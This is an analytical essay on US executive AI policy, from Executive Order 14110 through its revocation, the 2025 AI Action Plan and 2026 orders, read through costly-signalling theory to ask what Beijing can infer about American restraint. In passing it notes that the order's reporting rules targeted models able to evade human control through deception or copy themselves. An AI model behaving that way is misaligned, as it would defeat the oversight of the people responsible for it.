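# What US executive AI policy, from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan, tells Beijing about American restraint

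## The three documents and the question they raise for Beijing

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report to the government when they developed, or planned to develop, the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

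President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of many listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the reasons he gave there concerned diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which set out how the federal government would speed up AI development, build data centres and power supply, and spread American technology abroad. The plan's official web page opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

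So in under two years the American government demanded information about its companies' most powerful models, withdrew the demand, and announced that it meant to win. For the Chinese government, its main rival in the field, that sequence is evidence of how willing the United States is to hold back from AI capabilities that China would fear. It is also evidence of whether Beijing could rely on an American promise to hold back if a president can cancel it with a signature.

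### Orders, statutes, regulations, treaties and accords

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Orders are numbered and published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and each one cites the authority on which the president relies, according to Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The citation matters because an order can only direct officials to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Biden could demand reports from private companies only because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, gives the president authority over industry for national defence.

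A president can withdraw his own or a predecessor's executive order at any time without a vote in Congress. Trump said in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* that he had rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. Orders also usually end with a clause disclaiming any right enforceable in court against the United States, as the January revocation does, so a foreign government that welcomed an order would have no legal claim to keep it in force.

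A statute is much harder to make and to undo. It needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature (or two-thirds of both houses, if he vetoes it), and only another statute can change it. When Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress could change the statutory definition of AI. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior reports in *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026) that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and that Trump signed an order that December setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order could lead to lawsuits, but it could not void the state laws as the rejected statute would have done.

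Agency regulations fall between the two. Congress gives an agency the power to make rules on a subject, and the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule. To repeal the rule, it must usually repeat these steps, and a court can strike down the repeal if the agency gives poor reasons for it. Part of Order 14110 depended on this process, because Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud-computing firms to report foreign customers who trained large models. A proposed regulation is not binding until the agency makes it final.

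When Trump revoked Biden's order, he did not automatically repeal the measures agencies had taken under it, according to *AI*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, 2025). In a second order, on 23 January 2025, he told his advisers to review those measures (Federal Register, 2025).

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify one. It is the only one of these instruments that would give the United States an obligation to China itself. Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one, since presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate, but treaties commonly require months of notice, which a rival can use to prepare.

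The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has the least legal backing. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits of their most advanced models. No statute compels them to comply, though Arnold & Porter warn that a company that broke its public commitment could face a claim for deceptive practices. More than two months after the signing, officials and the companies were still setting dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

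The Action Plan belongs to none of these classes. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals, which take effect only when officials turn them into orders, budgets or rules.

Orders, memoranda, plans and accords all count as executive instruments because a president can issue and withdraw them without Congress. The main ones on AI since October 2023 appear below, except orders on schools, procurement and childhood cancer. Most of the entries for Trump's second term come from a White House list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, which omits Biden's orders. The date of Order 14141 comes from CounselStack, an online edition of federal law, and the number of Order 14409 comes from the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*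 (2026). The last entry comes from CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

| Date | Instrument |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence |
| 24 October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI |
| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141, Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure |
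| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148, Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive order, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence |
| 23 July 2025 | Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan |
| 23 July 2025 | Executive order, Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack |
| 23 July 2025 | Executive order, Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure |
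| 23 July 2025 | Executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government |
| 24 November 2025 | Executive order, Launching the Genesis Mission |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security |
| 5 June 2026 | Directive on AI in the National Security Enterprise |
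| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force (announcement) |

### Signals, promises and restraint

Political scientists and economists use four terms to describe what one government can learn from another's behavior. A *signal* is an observable act or statement from which a rival can learn about a government's intentions. *Cheap talk* is a statement that a government can make and go back on without losing anything. A *costly signal* is an act requiring a sacrifice that a restrained government would accept more readily than one pretending to be restrained. A *credible commitment* is a promise that the rival expects the government to keep.

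Suppose a man asks his sister for a loan and tells her that he has given up gambling. That is cheap talk, because he would say the same if he were still gambling. Now suppose he signs a register that obliges casinos to turn him away. Signing makes little difference to him if he has stopped, but it gets in his way if he plans to gamble on Friday, so it gives his sister some evidence that he has stopped. Whether it is also a commitment depends on the register's terms. If it binds him for five years, she can count on him next year, but if he can leave it with a phone call, she knows only what he intended on the day he signed.

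An executive order resembles the register that he can leave with a phone call, although cancelling an order may still do a president political harm. Order 14110 may have been honest evidence of what Biden wanted in 2023, but it could still be poor evidence of who would govern in 2025 or what that person would want.

*Restraint* means holding back from building, deploying or using an AI capability that a rival would fear. Each is a separate choice. A government could race to train the world's most capable model and still forbid its armed forces to let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It could also slow the training of new models while putting existing ones into all its weapons.

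Order 14110 did little to restrict the building of AI models. It required companies to report any model trained with more than an interim threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, but a company that had reported could still train a model ten times larger. The reports showed the government what companies were building, which it would probably need to know before it could limit anything.

The order treated the government's own use of AI separately. Under it, the White House budget office issued guidance on how civilian agencies should evaluate and monitor the systems they used, as the law firm Wiley describes in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). A Chinese analyst studying military use would have had to read the 2024 national security memorandum and the armed forces' own rules. Trump did not cancel that memorandum when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but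 he told his National Security Advisor to review all such memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

The Action Plan covers both building and using AI. The web page for *America's AI Action Plan* calls for America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which concerns building, and lists wider adoption of AI in the Department of Defense, which concerns use. The same list includes research on controlling AI systems and tests of the national security risks of frontier models (the most capable models of their time), so the promise to win is compatible with some caution about how to do it.

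### Why a rival would care

China's leaders might consider whether to delay a dangerous model so that their engineers can test it for longer. If the United States also delays, both countries are safer and neither falls behind, but if it presses ahead, China falls behind because it was cautious. The decision therefore depends partly on what Beijing expects Washington to do, and a government that expects the other side to race has less reason to hold back.

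Suppose Beijing believes the United States will hold back with probability *p*. Let *G* be what China gains by holding back rather than racing if the United States also holds back, and let *L* be what it loses by holding back rather than racing if the United States races. Holding back is then the better choice only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is three times the gain, Beijing needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of American restraint. The figures are invented, but they show why a modest drop in confidence could change Beijing's decision and why a modest rise might not.

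The argument assumes that *G* is positive, meaning that China's leaders would rather see both sides hold back than race against an America that was holding back. If they would rather race whatever Washington did, evidence of American restraint would matter to them only because it revealed an opportunity. The same doubt applies to how American leaders would respond to Chinese restraint.

### What the authors were trying to do

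None of this means that Biden or Trump was trying to send Beijing a message. The three documents mainly address Americans. The revocation also covered vaccination rules, clean cars and the order of succession at the Department of Agriculture, and its preamble does not mention AI.

The president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dean Ball, who helped draft it, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team had set out to work out what the federal government should do now so that America succeeds with advanced AI. The White House then promoted the plan by collecting endorsements from chip firms, software executives and business lobbies in *Wide Acclaim for President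 Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

The texts do mention other countries. In Order 14110, Biden committed to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Its introduction, which the think tank CNAS reproduces with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), compares the AI contest to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". American commentators readily understood this to be about China, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, on the legal site Lawfare, described the policy as one of AI supremacy "in the race with China".

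A text written for a home audience can still inform a foreign reader, even about things it was not meant to reveal. In one respect it may be more informative than a text written for foreigners, because officials who are not thinking about Beijing have no reason to feign restraint or resolve for its benefit. But they have domestic reasons to exaggerate. A new president gains from presenting his predecessor's policy as a disaster and his own as a victory, so a Chinese analyst who took every such claim as a statement of strategy would mostly be learning about American electoral politics.

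### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each has limits. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, can show what a rational observer should conclude from an order, given what the government gave up by issuing it and who would have accepted that loss. But it cannot show that Chinese leaders reason that way. The documents show what the government demanded and how it justified itself, but not whether anyone complied.

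The law shows how easily a president can undo a predecessor's commitments, and past cases show how often presidents have done so. Those cases are few, and none involved a technology that private companies were improving month by month. Experiments measure belief more directly, by showing volunteers a promise of restraint and measuring how much they trust it, but the volunteers are seldom the officials whose trust matters.

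American conduct up to December 2026 is harder to fake than a text, because export controls, military contracts and safety tests take money and political effort. But one act often fits several motives. Statements by Chinese officials and scholars come closest to a direct answer, though they need the most careful reading because the speakers also have audiences at home and in Washington. An official who privately believed in American restraint might see some advantage in denying it.

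## What signalling theory says a rival can learn from an order

Political scientists developed the theory of costly signals mainly to explain threats. A government that is ready to fight over territory will say so, because its rival may then back down, but a government that is bluffing will say the same thing. Promises of restraint have the same problem. A government that intends to hold back from some AI capability wants Beijing to believe its promise, and so does a government that intends to press ahead while China waits. Beijing therefore has to look for costly signals, which are actions that a government would be unlikely to take if its promise were insincere.

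### Tying hands and sinking costs

Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with arguing in the 1950s that a state could make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, compares this method with a second one.

A leader *ties hands* by arranging to be worse off later if he breaks his word. Fearon has in mind an *audience cost*, the political damage a leader suffers at home when he drops a public commitment. A leader *sinks costs* by spending something up front that he cannot get back, whatever he does afterwards. Fearon's example is mobilising troops.

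In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. A leader who has tied his hands loses nothing by it if the rival gives way, but if the rival stands firm, backing down will hurt him more than it would have otherwise. A government that tied its hands by committing to restraint would instead risk holding back while its rival raced.

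Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier writers had often confused. Burning money today doesn't change a government's reasons to break its promise tomorrow, so a sunk cost can work only by revealing what the government already wanted. Tied hands change what the government will want to do later, so they can reassure a rival who assumes the worst about the government's intentions.

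### Installment and reducible costs

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) observes that Fearon's two methods differ in two respects: when the government incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. If these can vary separately, there are four kinds of cost. Quek called the two that Fearon had left out *installment costs* and *reducible costs*, and tested all four kinds on American volunteers. CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* applied the scheme to AI in October 2023.

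| Cost | When the government pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Military example | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | Investment in more interpretable models |
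| Tied-hands | Later | Yes | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for dropping | Public statements of AI policy |

Installment costs can be large. Quek cites a Pentagon figure of $384 million for building the facilities that hold American nuclear weapons at allied airbases, and estimates that maintaining a single such base costs about $260 million a year. But the rival has to believe that the payments will continue. Some payments will continue because stopping would cost more. Where the government could stop, Quek argues that it may also need to tie its hands before anyone gives it credit for the future payments. He adds that the government incurs the sunk cost when it builds a base, not when it announces one.

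A reducible cost is an expense that a government takes on in advance and recovers, at least partly, if it does as it said. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Moving them was a nuisance in peacetime but would have reduced the harm if war came, so it made his threat to fight more believable.

When a state gives something up to make a promise of restraint credible, it has to get it back by *not* acting. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from two AI policy institutes, that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. They concede that this is far beyond what American officials would consider today.

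### Where an order, a revocation and a slogan belong

Order 14110 publicly stated a policy, which CSET would class as tying hands, and set a reporting rule that resembles registration, which CSET would class as a sunk cost. Analysts soon read the order this way. Within seven weeks of the signing, *Costly signaling* (Daniels 2023) discussed it and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy.

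The order's sunk cost to the government was small. *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2023) describes it as one of the longest orders in recent decades, with directives to dozens of federal agencies and certain companies, so officials did spend time on it. But they spent little new money. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the order provided no funding for the national AI research resource, a scheme to give academics access to computing power.

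Companies had to do the reporting. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a Chinese analyst might also treat the companies' reporting burden as a burden on the US government. Still, filing a report costs far less than training a frontier model.

Reporting was also an installment cost, since companies would have to keep filing reports and officials would have to keep reading them. But a later president could end it just by signing a new order.

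The order tied hands even less. An audience cost falls on the leader who breaks his own promise, or perhaps on his party, so it need not deter a successor from the opposing party. Biden might have lost political support by dropping his own order, but Trump had never promised to keep it. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised repeal, so Trump would have risked an audience cost by keeping the order.

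Even a leader who breaks his own promise may go unpunished. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 was an act rather than a statement, but Trump gave up almost nothing by doing it, because he spent no money and his supporters had been told to expect it. "Winning the race" is a statement, and a president gives up nothing by making it. According to CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025), the Action Plan contains over 100 recommendations for American dominance in AI. These are nonbinding, so issuing them also required giving up little.

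### How far one order should move Beijing's belief

Game theorists call a government's hidden disposition its *type*. A *restrained* government would hold back from building a dangerous model if China did the same, while a *competitive* one would build it anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington is restrained. Suppose also that a restrained government would have a 90 per cent chance of issuing an order like Biden's, and a competitive one a 60 per cent chance.

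Of 100 governments matching that description, 30 would be restrained, and 27 of those would issue the order. The other 70 would be competitive, and 42 of those would issue it. Restrained governments would therefore make up 27 of the 69 that issue the order, or about 39 per cent, so Beijing should raise its belief that the government is restrained from 30 to 39 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*), where *r* is the starting belief, *a* is the chance that a restrained government issues the order and *b* is the chance that a competitive one does.

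If a competitive government would issue the order with probability only 0.1, seven of the 70 do so. Of the 34 governments that issue it, 27 are restrained, so Beijing's belief that the government is restrained should rise to about 79 per cent.

The restrained government behaves the same way in both versions, but a competitive government is more likely to act like it in one than in the other. That difference can determine what Beijing does. If China needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of American restraint, as in the earlier example, it would hold back at 79 per cent and race at 39 per cent.

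The real order is probably nearer to 0.6 than to 0.1, because a government that wants to win also has its own uses for reports on the largest models. CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists keeping the country's advantage in the "global race for AI leadership" among the order's aims. On 2 June 2026 Trump, whose administration had published "Winning the Race", signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with the government before releasing them.

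But according to an article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he had withdrawn a more ambitious version the month before, saying it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. He had also revoked Biden's compulsory reporting rule on his first day back in office. At least one government that talks of a race seems to accept voluntary sharing but dislike firmer requirements. That might lower the figure for a compulsory order to 0.4, which would put Beijing's belief at 49 per cent.

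By the same arithmetic, if Washington had issued no order, Beijing's belief that it was restrained should have fallen from 30 to about 10 per cent, because with the 0.6 figure three restrained governments and 28 competitive ones issue nothing. A government earns little trust by taking a precaution that almost any government would take, but it loses a good deal by omitting it.

### How long the order would last

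Beijing also has to ask how long the order will stay in force. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each presidential election has a 50 per cent chance of bringing the other party to power, and that a new party revokes the order 90 per cent of the time. The order then has a 45 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of being revoked after one election and a 55 per cent chance of surviving. Its chance of surviving two elections is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent.

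This calculation assumes that a president never revokes his own party's order and that elections are independent of each other. Neither is quite true, but correcting them would not change the conclusion. If China needs the order to be in force after two elections, the chance of that is only 30 per cent, even if China is certain that Biden was sincere. If elections remain even contests, the chance of revocation after a change of party would have to fall from 90 per cent to about 27 per cent to give the order a 75 per cent chance of surviving both.

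A president can do much more to show that an order is sincere than to make it last. He could make the order stricter, so that a government intent on competing would be less likely to issue the same one. Beijing would then have more reason to believe he intended restraint, but his successor could still revoke the order. A stricter order might even be revoked sooner, since it gives opponents more reason to campaign against it.

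### Type shift and power shift

The standard models assume that a government's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest point out that it can change, because elections replace the people in charge and those who stay may come to want different things. They call this the *type shift* problem.

Patell and Guest also describe a *power shift* problem. AI might make the United States so strong that penalties which look serious today would no longer matter. A fine set today could be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times richer, and a country that had outgrown its rivals might care less about its reputation among them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still have some value, because a country that can prosper by out-innovating others gives something up if it rules them as a tyrant. But they doubt that this loss would be enough on its own to make a promise credible.

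Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States obtains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough AI-derived power to get its way over its rivals indefinitely. They ask whether it could convince those rivals beforehand that it would not use this power to threaten their survival. If it fails, a rival might start a preventive war while it still can. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a rival could act on the fear of it anyway.

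Sunk costs cannot signal restraint in this setting. Suppose that a preventive war would do 100 units of damage to each side, and that a decisive advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. (These numbers are invented to illustrate their model.) The restrained government would spend up to 100 to persuade China not to attack. The aggressive government would spend up to 150, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. Any amount high enough to deter the aggressive government is more than the restrained one would spend, so China cannot tell from the spending which kind of government it faces.

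The result assumes that both governments would suffer equally from war. If the restrained one feared war more, and would give up 200 to avoid it, a sunk cost of 175 would distinguish the two. Patell and Guest do not assume this difference, and it is hard to see how Beijing could check for it. But the example shows that sunk costs fail because the pretender has more at stake, which need not be true of every promise.

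Tying hands works better in the same model. If exploiting the advantage would bring a gain of 50 and a penalty of 60, even the aggressive government would not exploit it. Both governments make the promise and keep it, so China never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know.

In their appendix on type shift, Patell and Guest let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it has the advantage, *c* China's loss from a preventive war, and *V* the larger loss China would suffer if the United States exploited its power. China's expected loss is *pV* if it waits and *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If losing its sovereignty would be four times as bad as the war, China can tolerate up to a 25 per cent chance that the government turns aggressive.

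The formula assumes that a government that turned aggressive would exploit its power. But a penalty of 60 against a gain of 50 would stop the new government just as it stopped the old one, unless the new government valued dominance more highly or could abolish the penalty. It could abolish a penalty that rested on an executive order. But *p* must be much smaller than the chance that a new president revokes an order, because few presidents who would scrap a reporting rule would also use AI to destroy another state's independence.

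### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China is unsure of several things. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it against China's survival. Suppose Beijing puts the chances of these at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all three are true is then 10 per cent. If China would risk war at anything above 8 per cent, Washington could get below that threshold without proving its good intentions, because lowering the last figure from 50 per cent to 35 brings the total down to 7.

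The reassurance also needs to last only until China expects to catch up. If China expects to do so within six years, it needs to trust the United States for that long. Those six years would still include at least one presidential election, so the type shift problem is smaller but remains.

An executive instrument could contribute to this kind of reassurance. Patell and Guest mention a national security memorandum as one place where a president might adopt a policy of never striking first. They would combine it with measures that are harder to reverse, such as a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. They would also add regular diplomacy, which gives a rival fresh evidence about whoever is in office. They expect none of these measures to be enough alone.

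### What carries over to restraint in building

Patell and Guest study restraint in using decisive AI power and explicitly leave aside the choice not to build it. Order 14110 and the Action Plan deal largely with building, so Patell and Guest's conclusions need some adjustment to apply to them.

Type shift applies in full, since a new president can speed up AI development as easily as he can change how the government uses AI. Power shift also applies, but more gradually. As models become more useful, the reward for breaking a promise to hold back rises, so a penalty that would deter a company or a government this year may not deter it in five years.

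The argument against sunk costs is weaker for a six-month pause in training frontier models. A competitive government values its lead more than a restrained one does, so it loses more by pausing, which is the difference a costly signal needs. But the competitive government also gains more if its pause persuades China to stop, and it would have reason to fake a pause if it expected to restart sooner or faster than China could. A short pause that Washington could end overnight would therefore be much less convincing than a long one that let the lead shrink.

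Beijing can also watch the United States build AI, since data centres take years to construct and companies announce their models. It can fully test a promise not to exploit decisive power only after the United States has that power. Some AI development could still be hidden, and Patell and Guest note that ruling out a secret model might require intrusive tracking of large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

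Miles Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without credible signals of peaceful intent, countries and companies will skimp on safety to avoid being outcompeted. A rival can have this fear without expecting conquest, so modest reassurance could be worth having even if nobody is contemplating war.

By these standards, Order 14110 was a weak signal of American restraint in building AI. The United States gave up no computing time and none of its lead under the order, so a government intent on competing had little to lose by issuing it.

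### A revocation that everyone expected

Beijing could learn little new about American restraint from the repeal of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, because Republicans had promised it in their platform six months earlier.

Suppose that after the 2024 election Beijing thought it 20 per cent likely that the new government was restrained. Given the platform, it might have thought even a restrained Trump administration 90 per cent likely to revoke the order, and a competitive one 98 per cent likely. The revocation should then have lowered its 20 per cent estimate to about 19 per cent. These numbers are again invented, but any pair of high probabilities gives a similar result.

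Beijing would have learned most of this before the revocation. The Republican platform showed that the party would cancel the order, and the election result showed that it would be in power. By inauguration day the revocation was close to a formality. If Trump had kept the order, Beijing would have been surprised, and on the same numbers its belief should have jumped to about 56 per cent.

Beijing may still have learned something from the episode about American promises in general, and specifically about how long executive orders last. If Chinese officials had expected a new president to leave technical rules on AI alone, the platform and the revocation together gave them reason to doubt it. That lesson would hold even if Trump's private views on AI were identical to Biden's.

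### Hostile talk can be cheap too

Analysts often discount promises of restraint and take threats at face value. One argument for doing so is that people tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker. A government that intends to compete would like China to relax, so it gives up a chance to deceive Beijing when it announces a race.

But "win the race" also pleases voters, investors and members of Congress. A restrained government might say it for the same reasons, or to improve its bargaining position before negotiating limits with China. If a competitive government would adopt the slogan with probability 0.9 and a restrained one with probability 0.6, Beijing's belief in American restraint should fall from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent. This change is small, like the rise from 30 to 39 per cent after an order that most competitive governments would also have issued. *Beneficence Signaling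 in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that companies' ethical declarations reveal their intentions only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour. It seems reasonable to apply the same standard to a government's aggressive declarations.

Talk can sometimes inform a rival even when it does not directly harm the speaker. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2024) describes a state that risks losing an intermediate compromise by demanding a large concession. A state that cared less about the large concession would not take that risk, so a rival can learn something from the demand about how much the state wants the concession. Beijing could learn from the race slogan in a similar way. A restrained government that wanted both countries to slow down would endanger that outcome by announcing a race, so it might keep quiet.

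But the slogan would endanger that outcome only if Beijing took it seriously. If Chinese officials dismiss it as campaign language, restrained presidents can use it without risk and will do so, which makes the officials right to dismiss it. If the officials take it seriously, a restrained president has a reason to avoid it, so its use becomes informative. Either way of reading the slogan can sustain itself, and theory alone cannot show which one Beijing has adopted.

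The slogan might also tie a president's hands. Having promised victory, he could look weak if he later accepted limits, so the promise may make restraint politically harder even if he was never very attached to racing. Trump's withdrawal of the stricter AI order in May 2026 fits that account, but it fits equally well with his simply disliking the order.

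## What the order, its revocation and the Action Plan said and required

Most of Order 14110 gives government departments tasks with deadlines. Only a few passages in the 36-page official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), put duties on private companies. The main one is section 4.2, which a Chinese analyst would have to read closely to learn whether Biden was restraining AI development.

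### The duty to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing that it intended to. The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

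The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards against these uses did not exempt a model from the definition.

It is hard to measure such abilities in a model that nobody has trained yet. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Companies had to report:

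- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold;
- any cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second, the third threshold, would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes and the general threshold for models in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it (an illustrative figure) reaching the general threshold would take 29 days. So the cluster rule required owners to tell the government about any single site that could produce a reportable model within a month or so, even if they had announced no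 plan to train one.

For each cluster, the owner had to report its existence, location and total computing power. For each model, the developer had to describe current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy could run), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering.

Developers also had to report the results of *red-teaming*, or attacking a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on how to do it. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests,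 so before the guidance came out, a company that had run none could comply by saying so.

Section 4.2 specifies no penalty for failing to report, so any penalty would have had to come from the Defense Production Act. It also does not provide for publishing the reports. Beijing could read the reporting requirement in the Federal Register but could not see what companies told the government or what the government did with the information, so the signal consisted mostly of the requirement's announcement.

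### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

For the cloud-computing rules, Biden relied instead on emergency economic powers and a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer's training run for a large model that might help with cyberattacks, and to identify the customer.

Because many foreign customers buy computing power through a local reseller, the proposed rules would require American providers to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information. A further set of rules would require resellers to check each foreign customer's identity and keep a record of names, addresses, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

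The order refers to "our competitors" and foreign malicious actors without naming China, but a Chinese company that rented American computers to train a frontier model would have been an obvious subject of these reports. An American developer would have had to report more, since section 4.2 also covered its security measures and test results. Still, a reader in Beijing could reasonably see the cloud rules as a way to monitor China's AI industry, which Washington would want to do whether or not it meant to restrain its own.

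### What the order did not require

The order set no maximum model size and created no licence. Companies had to report planned training runs but could start them without waiting, and the order did not give Commerce the power to stop a run whose test results looked alarming.

The order was just as mild about releasing models. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Biden acknowledged in section 4.6 that users could then remove the safeguards. He told the Commerce Department to consult the public and send him a report on the risks and benefits within 270 days, and developers could keep publishing in the meantime.

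Two other passages did point towards firmer rules. In section 4.4, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of such models. Section 4.3 covered critical infrastructure such as power and water. Homeland Security had 180 days to build NIST's voluntary advice into its safety guidelines for operators. Within another 240 days, the White House was to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of the guidelines compulsory. If each stage had taken the full time allowed, the second deadline would have fallen in late December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office.

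The Trump administration later wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* that Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order did foreshadow regulation, but whether that regulation would have been onerous is a matter of opinion, because the order left its content to later decisions. For Beijing, the order was evidence that Washington was considering limits on its own companies but had not yet adopted any.

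### The parts that promoted American AI

Section 5 of the order is about attracting talent and business. Biden told the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visas for foreign AI experts and to consider easier routes to permanent residence. He ordered at least four new national AI research institutes, on top of the existing 25, and a program to train 500 new researchers by 2025. He also gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource for academics.

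Other provisions in the same section would help start-ups design chips and develop AI models for science. The Energy Department was to build AI tools to shorten permitting and environmental reviews. Biden wrote in a passage on principles that the companies and technologies of the future should be "made in America".

The order also encouraged the government to use AI. Section 4.3 gave the Defense Department and Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. Section 4.8 called for the national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum was to guide the armed forces and intelligence agencies in "the continued adoption of AI capabilities". The same section also called for it to set risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, in some contexts, of foreigners.

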